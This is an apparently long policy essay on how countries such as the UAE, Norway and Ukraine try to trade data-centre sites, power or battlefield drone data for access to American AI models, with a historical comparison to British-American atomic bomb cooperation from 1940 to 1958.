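A country that makes no chips can still offer an AI company land, electricity and quick permits. American developers want all of these, because the US power grid is congested and new data centres face growing opposition in many states. The United Arab Emirates has made the biggest offer, a campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts, about what five nuclear power plants produce. In return it has received chips and investment, but no known guarantee that it can use each new American model.

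### Control, diffusion and leverage

Before the Gulf projects began, it was unclear whether the US government would allow them. In a Carnegie Endowment essay written between Trump's election in November 2024 and his inauguration, the foreign policy researcher Sam Winter-Levy described three strategies the United States could follow.

Under a strategy of control, the United States would keep advanced chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of allies. The other Five Eyes countries would certainly belong, and Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea probably would. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Turkey would not. Supporters of control expect AI to become a primary tool of competition between states within a few years, so they think even a brief lead is worth protecting. Some also fear that a race among many countries would leave less time for safety testing than a race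 between two.

Under a diffusion strategy, American companies would sell as widely and quickly as they could. Its supporters compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread and benefited the countries that used it well the most. They also think refusing a customer helps a competitor. Winter-Levy mentions American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped rival space industries grow. Saudi Arabia, which couldn't freely buy American chips, had recently invested $400 million in the Chinese developer Zhipu.

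A strategy of leverage would use American technology to bargain with each country separately. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, researchers cited by Winter-Levy, would ask only for AI safety and security measures, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights from theft. Others would ask for votes at the United Nations, military bases or better terms of trade. Such bargains take time, and Washington has to guess correctly how badly the other side wants the chips. One industry source called national quotas a "trustometer" because they show every government how much Washington trusts it.

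Hosting a data centre does little for Japan under a strategy of control, because Japan would get access anyway. Under diffusion, a country mostly needs money to get access. Hosting matters most under leverage, when a country gets roughly the access it can bargain for, but Washington may then reopen the bargain whenever it wants something else.

### Chip tiers and the export programme

In its last days in office, the Biden administration tried both to control exports of advanced chips and to use them as leverage. The Commerce Department's rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Norway and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none. Every other country got a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's leading chips over three years,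 which its government could raise by accepting security conditions. This middle tier included the UAE, but also Poland and Portugal, which are NATO members.

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle objected publicly. Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying.

Policy then moved towards spreading American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it selects, for example with loans. The programme makes American AI easier to buy, but it doesn't entitle a buyer to the newest model or replace the export licences that chips may need. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) found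 few signs of other tools for involving allies in building data centres, and suspected that the administration was thinking mainly of the Gulf.

### What the UAE gave and received

On 15 May 2025 Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced that work had begun on the first gigawatt. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group with close ties to the ruling family, leads the consortium. 凤凰网's *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) reports that G42 is responsible for building the campus and will run it with several American companies, and puts the cost of the first phase at $30 billion. That phase includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle will operate.

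Very little of this is ready. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that in December 2026 G42's data centre company, Khazna, finished the two buildings that will hold the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, and began the tests they must pass before serving customers. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Saudi Arabia is following a similar plan. Its state-backed company Humain wants more than six gigawatts, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

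The chips have also come in smaller numbers than first reported. In May 2025 the two governments were reportedly discussing up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Microsoft has separate licences for its own data centres in the UAE.

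The UAE made several concessions in return. G42 had reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment before Microsoft could get licences for an earlier partnership with it. Under the 2025 agreement, the UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to stop chips from being passed on to others. It also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

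In exchange, its leaders heard that the campus would give the country wide access to AI. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said the finished campus would have enough compute for every government agency and business in the UAE to use the world's most advanced models. OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide. Neither statement includes a commitment to give the UAE new models when Americans get them, or to let it keep them during a dispute. Anton Leicht thinks the UAE couldn't have asked for much more, because even persuading Washington to export the chips was contentious. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued in *AI Arrives In The Middle East* that the Gulf deals strengthened America's own supply of compute, which helps explain why Washington accepted them.

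Abu Dhabi has since drawn closer to OpenAI. In *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, Lee (2026) reports a series of new agreements and discussions among funds in the region about taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A shareholding might make OpenAI more receptive to the UAE's requests, but it would not bind the Commerce Department.

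War has meanwhile weakened the UAE's main selling point, speed. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the country in March 2026. A month later, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and showed its position beside an air base used by American aircraft. The UAE now plans to spread the later phases over several smaller sites, some possibly underground, according to a Reuters report summarised in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Phillips-Robins and colleagues had estimated that a 100-megawatt site in the UAE would be worth about 3.5% more to its owner than one in the United States. It would be worth 1.7% less if the war delayed construction by six months and raised other costs moderately, and 7.8% less if the war lasted longer.

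### A comparison with Norway

Norway is a founding member of NATO with plenty of hydroelectric power. It was in the top tier of the January 2025 rule and needed no special agreement to import chips. That July, OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, a data centre near Narvik that the British company Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker would build. OpenAI later gave up part of its role, which Microsoft took over. Modern Power Systems reported that the Microsoft project would run entirely on renewable electricity and use grid capacity the developers had already secured.

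Anthropic also reportedly has a six-year contract in Norway, under which the company Volta will supply computing capacity at a former Bitcoin mine in Tydal (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic's Reported $10B Volta AI Deal in Norway*).

Norway got these projects on much easier terms than the UAE, without having to invest in American data centres or sell off Chinese holdings. But it doesn't seem to have used its stronger position to get access to models. Leicht sees the beginnings of such a bargain in Stargate Norway, but says the parties negotiated it before governments felt an urgent need to guarantee access. Neither Norway nor the UAE appeared on the reported list of countries admitted to Anthropic's Mythos programme in June 2026, though that list was incomplete.

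### Leicht's compute-for-access deal

In an interview with 80,000 Hours on 19 June 2026, during the cut-off of Fable 5, Leicht proposed that allies ask for more. A host country would help an American developer build a large data centre quickly, ideally a gigawatt within one to two years, in return for a contract guaranteeing its market the same access as the American market. If Norway were the host, for example, a developer that sold a new model to the public in the United States would have to sell it in Norway too.

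Cheap power would make the offer more attractive, but getting data centres running sooner would help more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical 100-megawatt site in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay costs the owner $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. They put the usual time from approval to first operation at 22 months in the UAE (before the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Subsidising electricity in Britain would give public money to a rich industry for a fairly small effect. Faster grid connections would do more and could cost taxpayers much less.

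Leicht would rather have allies sign with companies than with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into the talks. He cites the technology agreement between Britain and the United States, which ran into trouble after American negotiators raised food standards. But companies can also pull back. OpenAI backed away from its Stargate project in Britain, citing copyright rules and energy prices, and it had also reduced its role in Norway. A host would need penalties for a developer that changes its mind.

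The contract's main purpose is to give the company a reason to lobby. If Washington considered restricting foreign access, Nvidia and the developer could point to their billions of dollars in data centres abroad and ask officials to exempt the countries concerned. Some evidence suggests that such lobbying can work. Companies objected to the January 2025 rule and the government withdrew it within four months, although the new administration may have disliked the rule anyway.

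A developer could have honoured a contract for equal commercial access throughout June while its host country had neither Fable nor Mythos 5. Leicht called the Fable cut-off "a red herring" because no market had the model, so no market was worse off than the American one. The same reasoning applies to the following week, when only American organisations got Mythos 5 back, because that model had never been on general sale. For restricted models, Leicht expects allies to need shared security standards as well, including checks on companies' ties to China. His interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a Wired report that Anthropic's decision to give Mythos to the South Korean company SK Telecom had helped prompt the June order.

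A local data centre also protects against some dangers better than others. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht distinguishes three dangers. A supplier may keep raising prices, divert scarce compute to other customers, or cut a country off altogether. Competition between suppliers is the best protection against high prices. A local data centre helps most in a shortage, provided the host country has a contractual right to some of its compute. It helps against a complete cut-off only if the host can prevent or reverse one by threatening to switch the data centre off.

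### When a company would lobby for its host

Suppose an American developer owns a 100-megawatt data centre in an allied country. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a site of this size earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the host cuts the power, the developer loses that income but saves $20 million a month in running costs (a figure invented for this example), so its net loss is nearly $180 million a month.

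Washington now plans to stop the developer from selling its newest model in the host country, and the host says it may respond by cutting the power for as long as the restriction lasts. Lobbying would cost the developer the equivalent of $50 million, mostly in lost goodwill at the White House, and would raise the chance of an exemption by 20 percentage points. The developer should therefore lobby if it expects to lose more than $250 million under the restriction, or about six weeks without power, because a fifth of that loss equals the cost of lobbying.

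| Restriction and the host's likely response | Expected months without power | Expected loss | Value of lobbying | Cost of lobbying | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, 50% chance of a power cut | 6 | $1,080m | $216m | $50m | Lobby |
| One month, 50% chance of a power cut | 0.5 | $90m | $18m | $50m | Accept |
| One year, 5% chance of a power cut | 0.6 | $108m | $22m | $50m | Accept |
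| One year, certain power cut, but the White House threatens to hold up the next model | 12 | $2,160m | $432m | $1,000m | Accept |
| The same, with a one-gigawatt site | 12 | $21,600m | $4,320m | $1,000m | Lobby |

A short restriction isn't worth lobbying against. If a developer had known how soon Washington would lift the June order, it would have waited. A developer also won't lobby in response to a threat it doesn't believe. The size of the site matters too, because the developer has more to lose with a larger site, but its lobbying makes officials no angrier. This is a good reason for Leicht to ask for a gigawatt, and for small allies to host one big project instead of several small ones for different companies.

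The example leaves out the developer's lost sales in the host country. As long as compute is scarce, the developer can sell the same computing time to customers elsewhere, so losing one national market may cost it very little. The host's leverage therefore has to come almost entirely from the threat to the power supply.

It also assumes that the developer owns the site. In Tydal, Anthropic is reportedly Volta's customer. If a contract of that kind lets the customer stop paying when the power goes off, much of the loss falls on the local company and its lenders, who have far less influence in Washington. A host that wants an American company to lobby for it should insist that the company put its own money into the chips and buildings.

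### How well the threat would hold

An export ban would probably excuse the developer from its promise of access, as it would excuse other suppliers, and the host might get no damages. The host can avoid this problem with a clause that makes the power supply conditional on access, whatever the reason access is lost. But the banks' repayment would then depend on what the US government does. They would want higher interest, or the developer would build somewhere else. Only a host with an unusually good site could expect to get this clause.

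Cutting the power would hurt the host too. The host would lose about $5.5 million a month in electricity sales to a 100-megawatt site running constantly, at the 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume for the United States. It would lose more in taxes and jobs, and other investors would wonder whether their own projects were safe. If Washington had withheld only the newest model, the host might also lose access to the older ones after a power cut. A sensible government would probably start with something smaller, such as refusing permission to expand the site.

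The UAE would find even that difficult, since it relies on American forces for protection while Iran is threatening the campus. Norway relies on the United States for its defence against Russia. American officials know that both governments would be risking this protection, which matters much more to them than a data centre.

The developer's remote control of its servers limits what a host could gain by seizing the site. The developer can delete its model's weights before the host's engineers reach the servers. It doesn't need a kill switch in the chips to do this. Nvidia says its chips contain none, though members of Congress have proposed requiring chips to report their location. The host would keep the expensive chips and could run an open-weight model on them, but it would struggle to get spare parts and software updates. A power cut would still take away the developer's computing capacity,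 even if the host couldn't use the machines.

However, the host's threat is strongest just after the machines arrive and weakens as they age, because companies replace chips and servers every three to six years and the US government can refuse to license new ones. To support a ten-year access contract in its later years, the host would need to contribute something more.

American officials who oppose foreign sites are most likely to cite the risk of theft. Physical access makes it easier to copy model weights or recruit an employee who can. Winter-Levy points out that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 even though its systems were not on Saudi soil. Chinese spies might also find it easier to work in the Gulf than in the United States. Winter-Levy also considers the possibility of a government seizing a data centre if it believed a major breakthrough was near, as Egypt seized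 the Suez Canal in 1956.

Close allies have an advantage here because their security services already share intelligence with American ones and could agree to joint inspections. But a developer may still keep its newest model's weights in the United States and run older models at the foreign site, which frees American servers for the newest one. The host's customers could still use the newest model over the internet under an equal-access contract, but they would depend on servers in the United States. The host's only protection would be its control over the power supply to the local data centre, which would be running the older models.

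## Ukraine's battlefield data

Ukraine has new battlefield data to bargain with every day, whereas a country that hosts an AI developer's data centre loses influence over the developer as the chips age. Ukraine has little money or compute and no defence treaty with the United States. But since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, its forces have recorded more drone warfare than any other country's, except perhaps Russia's. President Trump had repeatedly said that Ukraine had no cards, but in January 2026 the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called these records one of its "cards" in negotiations and said that allies would be able to train AI models on them, according to The Independent's *Ukraine offers valuable wartime combat data to allies*.

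*Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends that other countries that cannot build frontier models follow Ukraine's approach and find something that the leading AI powers need, cannot easily produce and have to keep coming back for. Ukraine's offer has attracted several European governments and brought Ukraine some useful military help, but no publicly known access to a frontier model.

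### What Ukraine holds

Most of the data comes from DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to share video and track enemy positions. Avengers Labs, the defence ministry's platform for training AI models, holds 5 million video frames on which people have marked the targets, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, including the Shahed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. DELTA also logs more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets a day.

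Ukraine has far more unlabelled material. More than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes of footage daily, and other sensors record sound and radio jamming, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*. The ministry built a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, with the American software company Palantir. It holds ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets, and more than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it by June, as Hubina (2026) reported in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*.

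These figures come from the ministry, and the trade site DroneXL (2026) points out that nobody outside the system has audited them. The ministry also says its own model, trained on the Avengers data, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. That figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because a model that flagged every object would find nearly all the targets.

Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's cloud systems are outside the country, which presumably keeps them out of reach of most Russian missiles. Russia collects similar footage but is behind in organising it and lacks cloud storage. China might provide the storage in exchange for some of the data, which gives the United States another reason to want Ukraine's data.

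### Why the data helps drones more than frontier models

A pilot usually steers an attack drone over a radio link, and many missions fail because the enemy jams the link. A drone that can recognise its target doesn't need the link for the last part of the flight. To train the recognition model, developers run it on a frame, compare the target's predicted location with the labelled one and adjust the model's numbers slightly. After millions of repetitions, the model can find a tank that wasn't in its training data. It needs examples of tanks under branches, in smoke, at night and from odd angles, and of drivers swerving to escape. These scenes are hard to stage on a test range.

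The quality of the labels matters more than the volume of data. An AI developer for Ukraine's National Guard, known as "Walrus", told Euromaidan Press that labelling and cleaning are among the most expensive parts of the work, and that good labels matter far more than a good model. Another developer, "Jack", said that spotting a Shahed at long range and tracking a small drone at 200 metres are different problems that each need their own training.

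The United States has plenty of combat data, but Steckler and Winter-Levy note that most of it comes from overhead surveillance and operations against much weaker opponents. The Navy also captures only a minuscule share of the roughly 150 terabytes of sensor data its warships produce each day. The Pentagon could fix that with better storage, but the ships' data still wouldn't include footage of Russian armour under attack.

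Steckler and Winter-Levy see a similar gap in frontier language models. Armed forces increasingly use these models to rank targets and support decisions, although developers trained them largely on the open internet. The argument is weaker for these models because they have to cover almost every subject, and 5 million pictures of military equipment would add little. The largest public collections of captioned images are about a thousand times bigger.

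The records of what worked are probably more useful to a general model than the video. *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a British defence source confirmed Britain was considering the data for "decision support" as well as for identifying targets. But an army can give a finished model such records along with its question, without any new training. The army would get better answers, but the developer wouldn't need Ukraine any more than it did before.

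### Training inside the owner's systems

Ukraine's cabinet set the terms on 12 March 2026 in Resolution No. 310, which Asters' *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector* summarises. Companies apply to the defence ministry, which has 30 days to check them for sanctions and ties to Russia. Foreign defence authorities can get access under a treaty or a separate agreement. Each company's contract must state where and for how long it may use the platform, whether it pays, how the ministry will check on it and what happens if it breaks the rules. Ukrainian companies get the rights free. Nobody may extract or copy the data.

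Developers instead upload their code to a secure platform that trains and tests the model, according to the ministry's inspector general, Yurii Myronenko, in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI*. The ministry also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting, as Livingstone (2026) reported in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*.

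A foreign company still needs to take the trained model out of Ukraine. The resolution counts such models as military goods, and Asters notes that transferring them abroad remains subject to Ukrainian export controls. Ukraine therefore treats its footage much as Anthropic treats its model weights. Outsiders can use it but can't keep it, and the owner can end the arrangement.

Requiring partners to train models inside its platform considerably strengthens Ukraine's bargaining position. A partner with its own copy of the archive could train as many models as it liked, for any purpose, and pass the footage to others. Under the platform's restrictions, it gets a model for one task and has to come back when it wants to track a different kind of drone. But Ukraine would find it hard to recall a model once it is abroad.

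The data also loses value with age. In 2025 the UK government said that drone technology was changing every six weeks on average. If the archive lost a tenth of its value every six weeks (an invented figure), a partner that copied everything and left would have about 40% of the original value after a year. While the war lasts, this decline helps Ukraine because partners have to return for newer footage. The ministry's delay hurts Ukraine, however, since a partner may be training on tactics the Russians have already abandoned.

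A ceasefire would stop most of the flow of new data. By the same invented figure, the archive would lose half its value in about nine months, when Ukraine might still badly need foreign support. Pictures of tanks would keep their value longer than records of how drones got past a particular jammer.

Training on the owner's premises suits drone models partly because they are small. A frontier developer would need to bring its model and an enormous amount of compute to the data. It is unlikely to send its weights to the defence ministry of a country under constant Russian cyberattack, and Ukraine has refused to send its footage out. Either one side would have to give up the physical control that gives it leverage, or both would have to trust a data centre run by a third party.

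### What Ukraine has received

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in its March announcement, *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data*, that it expected faster progress on autonomous systems and new technology for the front in return for opening the data. Some of the main arrangements with governments since then are firmer than others.

| Partner | Status | What Ukraine offers | What Ukraine gets |
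|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, April 2026 | Signed agreement | Data from DELTA and other systems | Joint projects, including analysis of how weapons are used |
| United States, July 2026 | Statement of intent | Drones for American testing, but no data | Possible joint production of drones |
| Britain, August 2026 | Signed declaration, not legally binding | Training in Avengers Labs | Help from British researchers and companies, with pilot projects |
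| Denmark, November 2026 | Letter of intent | Training in Avengers Labs | Cooperation on defence AI |

The British deal is the best documented. Under the *Joint Declaration of Intent*, signed in Kyiv on 24 August, Britain and Ukraine plan to work on "co-developed models" and secure ways to share data and compute. This is closer to joint development than anything the United States has offered its allies on frontier AI, but it covers military systems, not general-purpose models. In September the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially for drones that must work without satellite navigation or good communications.

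Britain had also just allowed the missile maker MBDA to release classified information on British parts of the SCALP cruise missile, so that Ukraine could assemble it locally. DroneXL treats this as part of what Britain gave in exchange for the data. The UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology* mentions both decisions but lists only universities, researchers and companies as what Britain gives "in return". A link is plausible, since Ukraine was negotiating with the same government over both, but Britain had armed Ukraine for years before it saw any of this data.

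American companies have supplied military software too. Shield AI is working with Ukrainian manufacturers to put Hivemind, its system for flying drones autonomously, into their aircraft, according to Odessa Journal. The arrangement with Palantir is harder to assess because, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software* (2026), public releases omit its commercial terms and the division of data rights. Palantir has also agreed to develop AI for the British armed forces based on capabilities "already tested in Ukraine", according to the UK government's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*. A supplier can thus profit in other countries from Ukraine's experience, even if it takes no video from Ukraine.

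None of these systems is a frontier model. Ukraine was missing from the reported list of countries admitted to Anthropic's Mythos programme in June, though that list was incomplete. A Polish company, Beyond.pl, is providing chips to train small language models for Ukrainian courts and public services, but that arrangement is unrelated to the battlefield data.

By late August, the United States had not signed up for the data, according to DroneXL, even though its army secretary, Dan Driscoll, had just conceded that the Army had no match for DELTA. One likely reason is that the Pentagon can get much of the benefit of the footage by buying drones with models trained on it, without negotiating for the footage itself. The Ukrainian company SkyFall, which trained its interceptor drones on thousands of combat videos, won the first phase of an American drone competition in March.

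Ukraine also has little bargaining power. Steckler and Winter-Levy accept that it could not credibly threaten to withhold the data from the United States, whose support it needs to survive. They also accept that its immediate aim is to keep American military aid, and that a place in the AI economy matters much less. A British missile component may therefore be worth more to Kyiv than a subscription to Mythos.

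### Footage of people being killed

Some of the footage shows drones attacking soldiers who are trying to run or jump clear, and models trained on it will help other drones do the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, strongly opposes automated targeting without human oversight. Myronenko told UNITED24 Media that the AI only recommends a target and the operator decides. But Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a common use in which a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". In that case the operator seems to make no decision about the target, unless sending the drone counts as one.

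Sharing the data spreads this problem to countries whose rules Ukraine doesn't control. DroneXL argues that machine targeting is coming anyway, so the data should go to accountable armed forces. That is a fair argument for sharing it with Britain or Denmark, but only if the partner keeps to the purpose for which it got access. The first technology due from the British partnership combines Ukrainian data with buried fibre-optic sensors and is meant to protect a military site from "protestors" as well as spies, though Ukraine's soldiers did not collect the data to guard against British protesters.

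### Factory records as another allied dataset

Countries at peace have other records that AI developers might want. Steckler and Winter-Levy point to sensor and process data from Germany's smaller manufacturers and Japan's precision manufacturing sector, which could help train AI that controls machines and robots. For example, a Japanese machine tool can record cutting force, vibration and temperature as it makes a part, and an inspector later records whether the part was good. The inspector's result labels the sensor data, much as a Ukrainian operator labels an image by drawing a box around a tank.

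These records have some advantages over combat footage. Factories keep producing them in peacetime, and a robot that can grind a lens or fit a bearing has a much larger market than one that can find a tank. A general-purpose developer that wants its models to run machines would have a use for them. Training inside the manufacturer's own systems would protect trade secrets, as long as nobody could reconstruct those secrets from the finished model.

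But Japan's factory records belong to thousands of competing companies that store them in different formats, whereas Ukraine's defence ministry collects and labels its own footage and decides who may use it. An American developer needs only a few of the Japanese companies to agree, and it can pay them directly without promising Japan access to the resulting model. To bargain as Ukraine does, the Japanese government would first have to persuade manufacturers to pool their records and turn down private offers, probably by paying them.

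## Britain and the American atomic bomb, 1940 to 1958

Scientific knowledge can lose its bargaining value faster than battlefield footage. In 1941 Britain knew more than the United States about how to build an atomic bomb, but within a year American officials thought they could do without British help. Over the next sixteen years the United States let Britain into its bomb programme, shut it out and let it back in. Both governments have since published many of their papers, so we know fairly well what each side wanted at each stage.

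### Britain's early lead

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need between one and ten kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium. Other physicists had assumed it would need tons. A large factory might be able to separate the smaller amount from ordinary uranium. A British government committee code-named MAUD took up the idea and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years.

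American research was slower and concentrated on producing power. British scientists sent the Americans their findings and got little back, partly because the head of the American uranium committee had locked the British reports in a safe. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the MAUD findings to President Roosevelt in October 1941 and won approval for a much larger project. Two days later Roosevelt wrote to Churchill suggesting that the two countries might run the work jointly.

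Churchill did not reply until December, and only in general terms. British officials doubted that the Americans could keep a secret, although a Soviet spy in London, John Cairncross, had already passed the MAUD report to Moscow. They also feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone. Britain probably never had a better chance of an equal partnership. But the MAUD committee had concluded that the full-scale plants would have to be in the United States, so Britain was ahead only in the part of the work that needed few people and little money.

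### The Quebec Agreement of 1943

After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the United States greatly increased its spending on the project. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British programme, was warning Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have nothing to contribute to a merger. Bush and his deputy, James Conant, had already decided that they no longer needed British help. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the United States was doing nine-tenths of the work and should share as little as possible. In December Roosevelt agreed to restrict exchange to information Britain could use during the war. In response, Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether.

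British officials estimated that continuing the project alone would take about 20,000 workers, half a million tons of steel and priority over almost everything else, and that the bomb would probably still come too late to affect the war in Europe. Britain therefore could not credibly threaten to go alone, and the officials unanimously advised trying the Americans again first.

The Americans resumed cooperation for two reasons. By March 1943 Bush and Conant had concluded that a few British scientists would be worth the risk to secrecy. They wanted James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, to discuss bomb design, and the company building a plant to separate uranium wanted British comments on its plans. Churchill also pressed Roosevelt personally in May and July, and Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins told the president that he had made a firm commitment and would have to keep it. Bush was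 willing to let in a few useful specialists, but an agreement between the governments required Roosevelt's promise.

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. The two countries agreed never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against others or give others information about it without each other's consent. Because the United States bore most of the cost of production, Britain let the president decide how far Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war.

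A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials. Its members and their immediate advisers would share everything, and scientists would share fully with others in the same field. But the committee would approve case by case any sharing about the design, construction and operation of large plants, the know-how Britain would most need to make its own bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, used this exception to limit visitors to information about their own work. The joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, for example, received data from American research reactors but nothing from the reactors that made plutonium for bombs.

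The consent clauses worked unevenly. In July 1945 Britain formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, and the committee recorded the decision. No one knows what a British refusal would have achieved. The clause on third parties had more effect, but it restrained Britain. In 1944 American officials learned that Britain had secretly promised to share atomic information with France after the war in exchange for the use of its patents. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain broke the promise.

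The knowledge Britain's scientists gained proved more valuable than the vote. Members of the British mission led four of the groups at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. They came home with much of what Britain needed to know for its own programme, but there were serious gaps, such as how to work plutonium metal.

### Why Congress could end the exchange

In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, he and Churchill initialled a note saying that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials could not find their copy. Someone had misfiled it among naval papers, apparently because the project's code name, Tube Alloys, sounded like ship's equipment. In July 1945 the British sent the Americans a photograph of their own copy, which the State Department later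 printed with the covering letter, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War*.

President Truman made a fresh promise in November 1945, when he signed a statement with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a history by a State Department official, describes how the two sides soon disagreed about what the phrase meant. Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project and was entitled to American help in building plants. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. The Americans also disliked the idea of plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain.

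Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, and Truman signed it in August. The act classified almost all information about making bombs and their materials as "restricted data", barred sharing it with allies as well as enemies, and allowed the death penalty for the worst offences. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written a few days before.

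Congress could do this because in American law a later statute overrides a president's agreement. Roosevelt had made his promises alone. A statute would have overridden a ratified treaty too, but Congress would at least have known what it was overriding. Churchill later told the House of Commons that the subject had been too secret to reveal to Parliament, so "the question of ratification did not arise" in either country (Hansard, 1954). Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013).

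Senator Brien McMahon came to regret this. In February 1952 he said that Congress had framed his act without full knowledge of the facts, including the wartime agreements, according to The Spectator's *Atomic Competition* (1952). Churchill had shown him the text of the Quebec Agreement at the British embassy the month before. Churchill was convinced that Congress had passed the act out of ignorance, so he wanted a history of the wartime cooperation written to persuade it to change the law, according to University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954*.

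The senators who learned of the agreement in 1947 were mainly angry that a foreign government could veto the use of an American weapon. If Congress had known everything in 1946, it might have allowed more scientific exchange, but it would probably have attacked the consent clause a year earlier.

Spy cases made the British position much worse. While Congress was debating the act in early 1946, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. In February 1950 they arrested Klaus Fuchs, who had belonged to the British mission at Los Alamos. The two governments were then discussing a plan for Britain to limit its own programme in exchange for American bombs. Several senior Americans already opposed the plan, and the Fuchs case ended it. The next year Donald Maclean, a former British member of the Combined Policy Committee,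 fled to Moscow.

Espionage only partly explains the American reluctance to share. Truman's narrow reading of "cooperation" had more to do with reactors than with spies, and Americans had also spied for Moscow. But the arrests gave opponents of sharing a security argument that Britain could not rebut through any achievement in physics.

### What Britain got for its uranium

After the war, uranium was the one thing Britain still had that the Americans badly needed. The two countries had been buying it together, mostly from the Belgian Congo, and from 1946 they split new supplies equally. By late 1947 Britain had stockpiled about 3,200 tons, far more than it could use, while the American bomb programme was running short. An ally in that position might have expected to trade uranium for the information it wanted.

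Instead Britain gave up the uranium and its veto. In November 1947 senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper discussed the problem with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, and James Forrestal, the secretary of defense. According to Forrestal's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense*, Vandenberg said he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if the talks failed. Britain depended on that aid to recover from the war.

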